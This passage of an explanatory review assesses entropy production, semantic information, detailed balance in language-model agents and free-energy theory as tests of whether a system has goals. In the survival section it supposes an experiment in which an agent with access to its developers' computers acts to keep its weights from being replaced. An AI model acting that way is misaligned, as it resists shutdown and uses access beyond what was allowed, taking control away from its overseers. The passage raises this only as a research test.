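which depends on the width of the curve but not on where its centre is. With noise of variance 1, every step adds 1.42 nats. A ten-step path has an entropy of 14.2 nats whether the particle starts in the centre of the box or near a wall, and whether the pole is upright or hanging. Because S is the same everywhere, it never rises in any direction, and the force vanishes.

This is surprising because an upright pole can fall in many ways, but a wider range of endpoints doesn't mean a higher path entropy. Suppose one system doubles its distance from a balance point at every step, like a toppling pole, and another halves it, like a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl. Both receive noise of variance 1 at each step. After two steps, the first system's position has a variance of 5 and an entropy of 2.22 nats, and the second's has a variance of 1.25 and an entropy of 1.53 nats. The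 entropy of the whole path is 2.84 nats for both, because the only uncertainty about the path comes from the noise added at the two steps, which has the same variance in both systems. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) similarly concludes that the size of the random fluctuations determines the entropy of paths.

Kappen allows that the force can be real if the noise is stronger in some places than in others, if the walls absorb the particle, or if part of the system is hidden. Kappen thinks a hidden part might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole. Absorbing walls could explain the box, since Wissner-Gross and Freer assign zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. Kappen replies that they describe the collisions as elastic, meaning the particle bounces off without losing energy, and that such bounces don't change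 the entropy. In continuous time, path entropy becomes infinite. Measuring it relative to a reference motion instead would give a force, but the original paper doesn't specify a reference motion. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply.

The corridor is an example of the first exception. Suppose a walker chooses left, stay or right with equal probability. Each step adds 1.10 nats of path entropy in the three interior cells but only 0.64 in the end cells, where stepping into the wall and staying put have the same result. Over two steps, the path entropy is 2.20 nats from the middle and 1.43 from either end. The resulting force points to the middle, as Wissner-Gross and Freer would expect, but it comes entirely from what happens at the walls. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) describes a similar dependence. A ball that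 follows the paper's rule stays in the interior of a box because hitting a wall halves the ball's speed, and the calculation penalises paths on which this happens.

### Repairs and imitations

The most direct repair is to ignore variety that the system doesn't cause. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a single push by the agent affects the later trajectory. It adds noise to the observations, so a push whose effect grows over time is easier to detect than one whose effect fades. The measure therefore favours an upright pendulum over a hanging one, as the original idea was meant to. A weak motor controlled using this measure swung a pendulum upright in about 10 seconds, compared with 13 seconds using ordinary empowerment. But the repaired measure is itself a kind of empowerment, the maximum mutual information between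 one action and the trajectory after it, so it doesn't show whether the system is trying to achieve anything.

Another way to avoid Kappen's objection is to measure the variety of the agent's own actions. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022), agents try to keep their future actions, and optionally their future states, as varied as possible for as long as possible. One such agent lived in a grid of four rooms with food in the corners and died if it ran out of energy. It stored up energy and explored all four rooms, whereas an agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one source of food. When its energy was low, the variety-seeking agent headed for food with little or no randomness.

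This complicates attempts to infer goals from behaviour. While walking to the food, the agent would get a high MEG score for the goal of eating, although it seeks food only so that it can keep behaving unpredictably. In an unconstrained open space, the same agent would move at random and score zero. Giving weight to varied states as well as varied actions could also attract the agent to a room where it had no control, because the room moved it about at random whatever it did.

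Complicated behaviour can also arise in agents that don't look ahead. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) simulates random walkers that move into any empty neighbouring cell and stop when they touch at least two others. The walkers form long chains, which stretch across the grid once about 46% of the cells are filled, compared with about 59% when walkers are scattered at random. Someone who saw only the chains might think the walkers had been trying to link up.

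### Information that helps a system to last

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from continued existence, the one goal they think a physical system can have without anyone assigning it. They test whether the system uses information about its environment to keep existing. The experimenter scrambles the correlations between the system and its environment, waits, and checks whether the system has lasted less well than it would have with the correlations intact. Semantic information is the information whose loss makes the system last less well.

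For example, many birds hide food and remember where it is. If we moved each of these birds to a random forest, it would have the same memories, but they would no longer match its surroundings, and more of the birds would die within a year. If we moved rocks between fields, they would crumble no faster than before. A hurricane dissipates a huge amount of energy, but if we moved it to another area of warm sea and cool air, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. The test therefore distinguishes the bird from the hurricane, but entropy production does not.

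Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system has lasted by its viability, defined as the negative of its entropy. Suppose food is in one of two trees. An animal that finds it stays in one healthy state, while an animal that doesn't ends up in one of eight other states with equal probability. An animal that knows the right tree always stays healthy, so its final entropy is zero. If its knowledge is scrambled, it finds the food half the time, and its final entropy is 2.5 bits. Its 1 bit of knowledge is therefore worth 2.5 bits of viability. If the animal also had 1,000 bits of useless information about the forest, scrambling that information would change nothing, so it would still have only 1 bit of semantic information. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it.

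The researcher has to choose the boundary of the system, the length of time and the definition of viability. Negative entropy is convenient because it applies to everything, but a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider using a system's entropy production to measure how far it is from equilibrium, but they point out that this may have no clear relationship to its ability to maintain itself.

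Survival is hard to define for a trained AI model. If the system is the file of the model's weights, it is much like the rock. The weights hold much information about the world, but if Paris and Rome swapped names tomorrow, the file would be no more likely to disappear. It lasts because a data centre stores it, often in many copies. Negative entropy is also a poor measure of viability here, because a file that is certain to be deleted has as little entropy as one that is certain to survive. An experimenter would have to measure survival directly, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert's framework allows.

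If the system is instead a single run of an agent, the run often ends when the agent finishes its task. Scrambling what the agent knows about the task could make the run last longer, so that knowledge would have negative value, like the mutant bacterium's. Over several years, a model's knowledge does help it stay in service, because developers tend to keep the models that people find useful. But the same is true of a chess program, which does nothing to preserve itself.

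The test would be more revealing if a model could affect its own survival. Suppose an agent with access to its developers' computers reads that they will replace it on a certain date. The date is correct in half the runs and random in the other half. If the agent's weights survived the replacement more often when it was given the correct date, that would be good evidence that it was using the information to preserve itself. If the agent had a different goal that didn't require survival, its weights would survive equally often in both halves.

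## Reversibility measured in language model agents

The ring and the corridor suggest that entropy production is a poor guide to goals, but both are toy examples. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of irreversibility in real language models. This is a different group from the one behind EELMA. They found that several agents came close to detailed balance, in which every transition happens as often as its reverse in the long run. They interpret this as a sign that a model implicitly ranks states overall and tends to move towards the better ones.

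### States, jumps and closed loops

The agent in these experiments stores a state, such as a word or a formula. Software puts the state into a prompt, the model replies, and the software extracts a new state from the reply. Each call to the model counts as one jump, however much the model writes. The researchers estimate the probability T(f→g) of jumping from state f to each other state g by calling the model many times from f.

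If π(f) is the share of time the agent spends in f in the long run, detailed balance means that π(f) T(f→g) = π(g) T(g→f). We can define a potential V(f) = −ln π(f), which is lower for states that the agent visits more often. Rearranging then gives

ln [T(f→g) / T(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g)

Around a closed loop from A to B to C and back to A, the right-hand sides add up to V(A) − V(B) + V(B) − V(C) + V(C) − V(A) = 0. Because V cancels, the loop test requires only the jump probabilities. On the ring, each clockwise step contributes ln 4, so the ring fails the test because a lap adds up to 4.16 instead of 0.

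To estimate the potential, the researchers choose the values of V that minimise the sum of T(f→g) exp(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2) over all observed jumps. This sum penalises jumps to higher potential. For a single pair of states, it is smallest when V(f) − V(g) equals the log ratio above. The method returns a best-fitting potential even if detailed balance fails, so the researchers check how well the differences in V correlate with the measured log ratios.

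### Words whose letters add up to 100

In the first task, a model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26), such as WIZARDS, and has to produce another such word. Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

Claude nearly always ended up at ATTITUDE, and the starting word made little difference. It jumped from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 attempts and from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in 31 of 3,542, so PERSONAL's potential is higher by ln(3,542/31) = 4.7. When the researchers ran chains of ten jumps from 100 starting points, including nonsense such as ZZXX, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE.

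Claude's results hardly test detailed balance, however. All its two-way jumps were between ATTITUDE and one other word, so they formed no loops. Detailed balance between those words therefore follows from the layout, as it did in the corridor. GPT-5 Nano's results can test it, because they include 140 sets of three words with jumps in both directions between every pair. The sums around these loops were zero to within sampling error.

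### A formula-fitting agent and the controls

The second agent searched for a formula to fit a dataset, using several language models and varied prompts. The researchers recorded 50,228 jumps among 7,484 formulas. Differences in potential correlated with the log ratios at 0.92, and 620 loops were roughly consistent with detailed balance.

They then used an automated search to find an explicit 49-parameter rule that assigns a potential to any formula from features such as its complexity. Of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.6% lowered the potential, 25.8% raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The researchers fitted the rule to the same database, so this isn't a test on new data.

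For comparison, they built an agent for which the condition fails. The model receives a string of random integers and predicts the next one, and the software uses the prediction as the seed for a new random string. The states therefore carry no meaning that the model could use. The table compares the correlations with two controls. One picks the destination of every jump at random, and the other simulates the same amount of data from an agent that obeys detailed balance.

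| Agent | Two-way pairs | Correlation | Random destinations | Simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S (Qwen2.5) | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 (Qwen2.5) | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 (Qwen2.5) | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
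| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The method can therefore detect when detailed balance fails, but the evidence that it holds generally is uneven. Two of the high correlations are based on 15 and 7 pairs, and the five-letter words are not much closer to detailed balance than the random strings.

### Direction without entropy production

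If Song and colleagues are right, an agent can move in a clear direction while producing almost no entropy. Claude moved toward ATTITUDE from nearly any word. Once there, it would move to PERSONAL about nine times per thousand attempts and come straight back each time. A long record of these two words would look the same forward and backward, so an auditor who took low entropy production as a sign of aimlessness would miss the attraction to ATTITUDE.

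The 70% figure for the formula-fitting agent is compatible with this. Under exact detailed balance, a long undisturbed run would have equal numbers of upward and downward jumps. The researchers instead set the software to pick starting formulas almost uniformly, which kept returning the agent to high starting points. An observer can detect direction by moving a system away from its usual states and watching it return, whereas entropy production is normally calculated from the steady state.

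### Jumps that nobody saw in reverse

The correlation and the loop test use only pairs of states with jumps in both directions, so they could exclude the most irreversible behaviour. For example, a walker that always went clockwise round the ring would have infinite entropy production, but neither test would have any data on it because it would never make a return jump.

Most pairs were one-way. The formula-fitting agent had 18,935 one-way pairs and about 1,300 two-way pairs, while GPT-5 Nano had 8,805 one-way and 329 two-way. Of GPT-5 Nano's 645 words, 630 formed a group in which it could get from any word to any other in one or more jumps. Each one-way jump within that group was therefore part of a loop that was never observed in reverse.

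Many of the missing jumps may just be rare. GPT-5 Nano made only about two jumps for each distinct transition, and most one-way pairs came from a single jump. For most of these pairs, the researchers found that the potential dropped enough to explain why no return appeared. Still, so little data can't rule out moderate circulation. If the agent made each of two opposite jumps twice, the log ratio has a standard error of about 1, and the sum around a loop of three such pairs has a standard error of about 1.7. One direction around a single loop would have to be about 30 times as likely as the other to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Pooling many loops helps, but some share the same pairs, so they aren't independent.

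A high correlation is also weaker evidence of detailed balance than it seems, because large differences in potential can hide substantial circulation. Suppose the log ratios around a loop are 6, 4 and −7. They add up to 3, so the agent is 20 times as likely to go round one way as the other. The closest potential, by least squares, has differences of 5, 3 and −8, and these still correlate with the log ratios at 0.985 if we count each pair in both directions. When the researchers restricted the formula-fitting data to the best-sampled states, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82 and the scatter rose slightly above what sampling error would produce. They attribute this to a mismatch between the overall fit and this subset, but a small departure from detailed balance could also explain it.

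### Agents that remember

The tests assume that the next state depends only on the current one. This is true by design in the word task, because each prompt contains a single word. Song and colleagues argue that the assumption also suits long-running agents, whose history outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, so they have to work from a condensed summary.

Measuring reversibility suits language model agents only if the recorded state includes everything that affects what the agent does next. A coding agent's next step may depend on its files, its notes and which fixes have already failed. A state that includes all of these may never recur, leaving no return jumps to count. If the state is the full transcript, which only grows, every jump is irreversible whatever the agent is doing. If the state is just the name of the current file, an agent that returns to a file with new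 information looks as though it has undone its work. The formula-fitting agent avoids these problems because it can freely propose an old formula again, whereas other agents can take actions they can't undo, such as sending an email.

Detailed balance between stored states also doesn't imply reversibility at a finer level. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) notes that the steps of a model's written reasoning don't generally satisfy detailed balance. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports indirect evidence that a grid of language model agents, each influenced by its neighbours, violates it too.

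### A goal or a habit

Song and colleagues suggest that the potential might reflect how far the model perceives a state to be from the goal. The word task gives little support for this. Every valid word meets the requirement equally well, so ATTITUDE is no closer to the goal than PERSONAL. It is actually the worst word to continue from, because 98% of Claude's attempts from there failed to produce a valid new word. For the formula task, Song and colleagues note that formulas with lower potential don't necessarily fit the data better.

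An agent that gives some answers more often than others, whatever the prompt, can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent ignores its prompt and always outputs X with probability 0.5, Y with probability 0.3 and Z with probability 0.2. Going from X to Y to Z and back to X has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, and the reverse route has the same three factors in a different order, so the agent satisfies detailed balance exactly. Its potential only measures how often it gives each answer. The control with random destinations doesn't address this explanation, because it removes the differences in answer frequency along with everything else. A better control would preserve each answer's overall frequency but break the connection between answers and prompts.

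The best evidence that a potential can reveal something like a goal comes from a follow-up with a known reward. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next item from a set of 8 safety tests or 12 steps in checking a physics solution. Each item carried a fixed reward, which the prompt didn't reveal. In theory, ideal training changes the probabilities to

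T(f→g) = Q(f→g) exp(R/β) / Z

where Q is the probability before training, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is like the Boltzmann formula in MEG, with the model's old habits in place of uniform guessing. If three choices start out equally likely and only one carries a reward of 1, then β = 0.5 raises its probability from 33% to 79%.

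Over eight rounds of training, the model's choices fitted a potential increasingly well. The researchers estimated this potential without using the rewards, and its correlation with the potential predicted from the rewards was 0.86 for the safety tests and 0.61 for the physics steps. Similar trends appeared when they reworded the prompts or swapped the answers' codes, so the model hadn't just learnt to favour certain codes. But in the safety task, the model could reach any item by naming it. The experiment shows that a potential can recover a trained preference, but it doesn't show that the model would overcome obstacles to satisfy that preference.

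Song and Zhu also added rewards that depended on both where the model came from and where it went. Training still increased the average reward, but the final correlation with a potential fell from 0.78 to 0.46 as these rewards outweighed the others. A guard whose goal is to keep patrolling clockwise is an extreme case, since no ranking of places explains the route. Lacking a potential is therefore not evidence that a system lacks a goal.

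The steepness of a potential is also a poor measure of how strongly an agent pursues something. Song and colleagues calculate that if the software accepts a new state only when several of the model's answers agree, the potential grows roughly in proportion to the number of matching answers required, even though the model is unchanged. To test whether the potential reflects a goal, an experimenter could give the formula-fitting agent data with a different best formula and see whether the potential's lowest point moves to that formula.

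### What brain recordings reveal about the method

Neuroscientists have estimated irreversibility from recordings for longer. In *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020) used brain scans of 590 adults at rest and during seven tasks. They grouped activity patterns into eight states and compared how often the brain moved between them in each direction. At rest, the brain was close to detailed balance. Entropy production was 20 times higher during a task that required physical movement, and in a memory task it doubled when the task became harder.

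These results suggest that irreversibility tracks activity and mental effort. They don't suggest that it tracks having a goal, because the participants at rest also had a goal, to keep still as instructed. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of studies found more irreversibility during tasks than at rest, but that different methods rank the seven tasks differently.

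The researchers described the brain with eight states because that was the largest number for which they saw every possible transition in every task. This avoids one-way pairs without discarding any, but it makes the description very coarse. Merging states can cancel differences between forward and backward movement but can't create them, so with unlimited data the estimate is a lower bound. On the ring, for example, recording only whether the walker is in cell A hides the circulation completely.

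Leaving out variables can also hide irreversibility. *Decomposing the local arrow of time in interacting systems* (Lynn, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three switches, in which the third tends to be on when exactly one of the other two is on. Any two switches look perfectly reversible, and the irreversibility appears only when we observe all three. An auditor who sees an agent's actions but not its memory or files may likewise miss most of the irreversibility.

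Limited data can push the estimate in the other direction. If an agent is equally likely to make two opposite jumps but happens to make one three times and the other once, the formula gives (3 − 1) ln 3 = 2.2 nats for those four jumps, although the true value is zero. Shuffling the record destroys its time order, so any irreversibility still measured must come from the method. In the brain scans, the apparent circulation vanished after shuffling.

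Even a complete recording may reveal little about where the irreversibility comes from. In the 2022 work, the researchers also analysed earlier recordings of nerve cells in a salamander's retina. The cells' activity was more irreversible in response to a moving bar whose motion looked the same in reverse than in response to a natural film. In AI systems, irreversibility can instead reflect what a model has to predict. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) describes trained models that predicted circulating data much worse when the researchers removed the models' irreversibility. Removing it did not worsen predictions when the data simply settled down.

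### How coding choices can reverse a result

To analyse a recording, researchers first have to turn it into symbols. *Irreversibility of symbolic time series* (Arola-Fernández and Lacasa, 2023) proves that a long record with only two symbols can't show irreversibility in sequences of fewer than four symbols. Suppose an agent repeats the pattern think, think, act, think, act, act. Every pair and every triple of steps is as common as its reverse. But "think, think, act, think" occurs once in every cycle, while its reverse, "think, act, think, think", never occurs. An auditor who counted only single transitions would conclude that the agent was reversible.

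*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) defines an entropy production for language models that allows each word to depend on everything before it. It compares the probability a model gives to a text with the probability the same model gives to the text in reverse. Reversing individual tokens (words or parts of words) produces very high values, mainly because the result is ungrammatical, as in "book a is This". Sagawa therefore also reversed the order of whole sentences. With GPT-2, stories in which each event led to the next then scored significantly higher than lists of unrelated facts in three of five sets of texts. With the larger Qwen3-4B, they did so in all five. The measure responds to the events in the text, so a story about a glass that falls and breaks may score highly whether or not the model that wrote it had a goal.

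Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, repeated the test with all 24 orders of each text's four sentences. The original order tended to rank above the middle. On Sagawa's texts, Taguchi calculated that the causal order of the events accounted for 71–93% of this advantage, depending on the model. This share fell to 10–19% when Taguchi left out a single space at the start of each text.

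The space matters because these models use different tokens for a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space. Without the space, moving the first sentence leaves two tokens where they would never normally appear. The model then assigns the rearranged text a lower probability, whatever it describes. An earlier version of Taguchi's paper left out the space and reached the opposite conclusion, and Taguchi has since withdrawn it.

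Taguchi also tested models that can fill in the words of a text in any order. One test compared the probability a model gives a text when filling it in from left to right with the probability it gives the same text from right to left. The two are equal if the model's predictions are fully consistent, so this comparison has a natural zero for every text, as true entropy production does. It barely distinguished causal stories from unrelated facts. Comparing each text with a version whose sentences were in reverse order distinguished them clearly in two of the same models, but this compares two different texts and has no natural zero. Taguchi concludes that a measure's ability to pick out causal stories is no evidence that it measures entropy production.

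## Free energy, Markov blankets and active inference

Variational free energy measures how poorly a model of the world accounts for what a system observes. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others argue that anything that keeps itself separate from its surroundings, from a cell to a person, behaves as though it were minimising this quantity. Free energy looks like a natural measure of agency because such a system seems to hold beliefs about the world and act on them, but stones and candles may fit the same description.

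### Surprise and free energy

The formula, as Beni and Friston (2024) give it in *Carving teleology at its joints*, is

F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)]

Here o is an observation, s is the hidden state of the world that produced it, P is the system's model of the joint probability of o and s, and Q is the system's current belief about s, expressed as a probability distribution. The first term is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln [Q(s)/P(s|o)] under Q. It is zero when Q matches the posterior P(s|o) given by Bayes' rule and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

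Suppose a mouse thinks there is a 25% chance that a cat is nearby. It expects to hear rustling with probability 0.9 if there is a cat and 0.3 if there isn't. Rustling then has an overall probability of 0.45 and a surprise of −ln 0.45 = 0.80 nats. By Bayes' rule, a mouse that hears rustling should raise its estimate to 50%. If it sticks to 25%, its belief diverges from the Bayesian answer by 0.13 nats, and its free energy is the sum of surprise and divergence, 0.93 nats. Updating to 50% removes the divergence and lowers the free energy to 0.80 nats.

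Action can also lower free energy by changing what the system observes next. Beni and Friston give the example of an animal that feels too warm. It can update its beliefs to conclude that it is hot, or move into the shade, which brings its temperature back to what its model predicted. The theory treats the comfortable temperature as the expected one, so a single set of probabilities describes both what usually happens to the animal and what it wants.

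This makes it hard to tell a preference from a mere regularity. In the five-cell corridor, the walker steps right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, so in the long run it spends four times as much time in each cell as in the one to its left. If its model consists of these long-run frequencies and it can see which cell it is in, the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprise.

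| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative time spent | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Share of time | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 75.1% |
| Surprise (nats) | 5.83 | 4.45 | 3.06 | 1.67 | 0.29 |

A walker that starts at the left-hand end reduces its surprise from 5.83 to 0.29 nats by the time it reaches the right-hand end. A ball on a slope with five ledges, jostled down one ledge with probability 0.8 and up one with probability 0.2, shows the same fall in surprise as it moves from the top ledge to the bottom. The fall therefore doesn't show that the walker expected to be at the right-hand end and acted to fulfil that expectation. Surprise falls in both cases because unsurprising states are, by definition, the ones where the system spends most of its time, and any system that settles into a regular pattern will move from rarer states to more common ones.

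Surprise in this sense is the potential that Song, Cao and colleagues estimated for language model agents, so it can reflect a habit as easily as a goal. On the three-cell ring, surprise is 1.10 nats in every cell, so it never falls, even if the walker is a guard determined to keep circling.

### Blankets, inference and planning

Work on free energy combines several claims that need separate evidence. One is that a system has a Markov blanket, and another is that its internal states perform inference about its surroundings. The most demanding is that the system plans by minimising expected free energy.

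A Markov blanket is a set of boundary variables that makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent once we know its state. If x is the inside, y the outside and b the blanket, then

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

The usual example of a Markov blanket is a cell membrane. If we know the membrane's full state at some moment, we should learn nothing more about the fluid around the cell by looking inside it. Researchers often divide the blanket into sensory variables, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables, through which the inside affects the outside.

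The claim about inference builds on this, and Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) set out the argument in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*. It starts with a system that has a blanket and has settled into a steady state, a pattern that persists despite random disturbances. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely state of the inside and a range of likely states of the outside. An observer can pair these and treat the inside as encoding a belief about the outside. The free energy principle is that, under further assumptions, the inside then changes, on average, in the direction that reduces free energy.

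Such a belief can involve very little. If the surface of a stone outdoors is warm, its core is probably warm too, and the sun has probably been out. An observer can therefore interpret the core's temperature as a belief about the weather, even though that temperature doesn't guide any action.

The main objection to using the free energy principle to detect agents is that it makes agency universal. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that pendulums, power grids and candles may all have a probabilistic steady state, just as organisms do. It says a theory of agency has to explain when a system regenerates its own organisation and depends on it to continue existing. The paper keeps Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools, but doesn't use them to decide what is an agent.

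Supporters could answer that the conditions are stricter than they seem, so not every pendulum or candle qualifies. But a strict reading may also exclude most living things.

### Boundaries that are not blankets

A boundary need not be a Markov blanket, even if two things interact only through it. Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random every second, and a camera on either side of it has a screen showing the light's colour one second ago. The cameras have no effect on each other, but their screens always match, and the light's present colour is independent of what they show. Given the state of the light, the screens therefore still share 1 bit of mutual information, and a blanket would require zero. The inside and the outside of a system can likewise both retain information about the boundary's past.

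Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the conditions on the simplest suitable systems, in which the variables influence each other weakly and in proportion to their values, with some random noise. When they counted only the direct effects of each variable, the boundary was a Markov blanket. When they included the next-largest effects, links appeared between inside and outside that cancelled out only for special combinations of values. A few systems, such as those with two layers of boundary, were exceptions, but most of those also failed once the influences became stronger.

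Physicists split the motion of such a system into a part that reduces surprise and a part that circulates without changing surprise. The corridor walker's drift reduces surprise, and the ring walker's is pure circulation. Deriving the principle also requires assuming that no circulation crosses between the inside, the boundary and the outside. In these systems, that is possible only if the parts influence each other equally strongly. Perception rarely meets this condition, since an eye responds to the sun without affecting it.

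Aguilera and colleagues consider another step more troubling, because it fails even when the other conditions hold. The derivation equates the change in the most likely state of the outside as the system moves with the average change over all the times the boundary is in its present state. This average ignores how the system got there. In weakly coupled systems that meet the condition on circulation, the average change is approximately zero while the most likely state keeps changing. They found the two approximately equal only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it, although the theory is meant to explain how agents act on their environment.

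Some supporters now claim only that systems perform inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that organisms maximise their evolutionary fitness on average. Even if that is true of a population, we can infer little from it about what a particular animal will do next, and an auditor usually wants to know about a particular agent.

Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa wrote a reply about sparse coupling, where each variable interacts directly with only a few others. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) summarises the reply: Heins and Da Costa argue that blankets may appear in systems with many variables and local interactions. They assume that surprise increases with the square of the distance from the most likely state, as it does for a bell curve. The traffic light has only three variables,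 so it doesn't refute their argument, but it does show that sparse coupling alone isn't enough to produce a blanket.

*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard*, which Heins also co-wrote, tests two less convenient systems. Both have six variables, and in both the inside and the outside interact only through a boundary. One consists of two Lorenz systems (sets of three equations known for chaotic behaviour) joined through one variable each. An earlier analysis had found a blanket after approximating the system's distribution with a bell curve. Heins and his co-authors instead simulated ten million trajectories and estimated the distribution directly. The inside and outside still shared information when the researchers held the boundary fixed, but almost none when they disconnected the two halves.

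The other system is a network of six on-off units, based on a model of magnetism. If the two units in each pair influence each other equally, the network reaches equilibrium, and its states have probabilities proportional to exp(−E), where E is the energy. Because the coupling is sparse, E is the sum of one term for the inside and boundary and another for the boundary and outside. The inside and outside are therefore independent once the boundary is fixed, so there is an exact blanket. Making the influences unequal removed the blanket. Across 10,000 random networks per setting, those with higher entropy production tended to be further from having a blanket.

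Markov blankets work best for systems that look the same forward and backward in time, which is awkward for a theory of life because organisms survive by staying far from equilibrium. But Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that six variables is very few, and whether large systems behave better is an open question.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) restores the blanket by using the boundary's whole history instead of its state at one moment. If we know every colour the traffic light has shown, we know what is on both screens, so we learn nothing more about one by looking at the other. This works for any two things that interact only through a boundary, as long as the noise is independent.

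If the record of everything a language model agent receives and produces is complete, it is a blanket of this kind, and the same is true for a pocket calculator. Using histories makes the blanket condition hold, but it then holds for nearly every system, so it can't distinguish agents from other systems.

### Finding objects with blankets

Beck and Ramstead accept that a Markov blanket is not enough to make something an object, since every microscopic element has one at any moment. They add a simplicity principle, under which the best boundaries give the most compact description of the whole system. Their algorithm searches for such boundaries in data.

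The algorithm starts from measurements taken over time, such as the angles of swinging balls. At each moment it labels every measured element as environment, boundary or interior. Labels can change, but an element cannot go straight from environment to interior. The algorithm also fits a small group of summary variables for each label, and allows the interior and the environment to influence each other only through the boundary. It then alternates between finding the most probable labels given the summary variables and estimating the summary variables given the labels, and updates the rules that govern both.

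This procedure minimises the variational free energy of the researchers' model of the data, not that of the objects, a difference Beck and Ramstead emphasise. In most of the literature, an object minimises its own surprise by definition, while here a label is good if it reduces the surprise of whoever uses it. This is close to Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified by how well it predicts behaviour.

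The researchers tried the algorithm on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. In the most common solution, the swinging balls were the object, the stationary balls were the environment, and a ball belonged to the boundary only during a collision. In the next most common, the stationary balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both are reasonable ways to divide up the toy, and no fact about the toy makes one more correct than the other.

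On a burning fuse, the algorithm usually identified the flame as a moving object, which matters because critics had cited flames as things without a fixed boundary. But the summary variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the interior variable tracked the heat released. On a single Lorenz system, the algorithm labelled one half of the trajectory "object" and the other half "environment", though it could equally have swapped the labels. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, it found five objects, including a nucleus and a membrane at different stages of development.

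These are objects, not agents. Both a swinging ball and a cell pass the test, and none of the steps checks whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Beck and Ramstead define two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way over time. So if we record only their positions, an agent in the corridor and a speck of dust with the same step probabilities are the same type of object.

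The algorithm might help with the earlier problem of deciding where an agent ends and its environment begins, which is not obvious when several language models share files and tools. But the version the researchers tested assumes simple linear dynamics, and they say it can't be relied on for prediction.

### Expected free energy in a T-maze

The claim that a system plans is more promising, because a stone clearly doesn't. In active inference, an agent chooses actions by minimising expected free energy. One common way to write this is

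G(a) = expected surprise of the outcomes − expected information gain

Surprise here is measured relative to the agent's preferences, which the theory represents as probabilities, so the outcomes it most prefers are the least surprising. Subtracting the information gain lowers G for actions that teach the agent something, which makes the agent curious.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, apply this to a simple T-maze. A simulated mouse can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side has cheese and the other has an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The cue is an arrow that points to the cheese. Once the mouse has gone left or right, it can't leave. It plans only one step ahead, so it can't work out that reading the arrow will lead to cheese later.

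Suppose its preferences are 0.5 for cheese, 0.1 for a shock and 0.2 for seeing an arrow in either direction.

| First action | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 2.16 bits | 0 | 2.16 bits |
| Cue | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 1.32 bits |

The information gain makes the mouse look at the arrow first and then go to the cheese, instead of gambling on one side. A stronger preference for cheese can reverse this. If the mouse assigns a preference of 0.7 to cheese and 0.1 to each other outcome, looking at the arrow still has an expected free energy of 2.32 bits, but going straight to one side now has only 1.92, so the mouse gambles.

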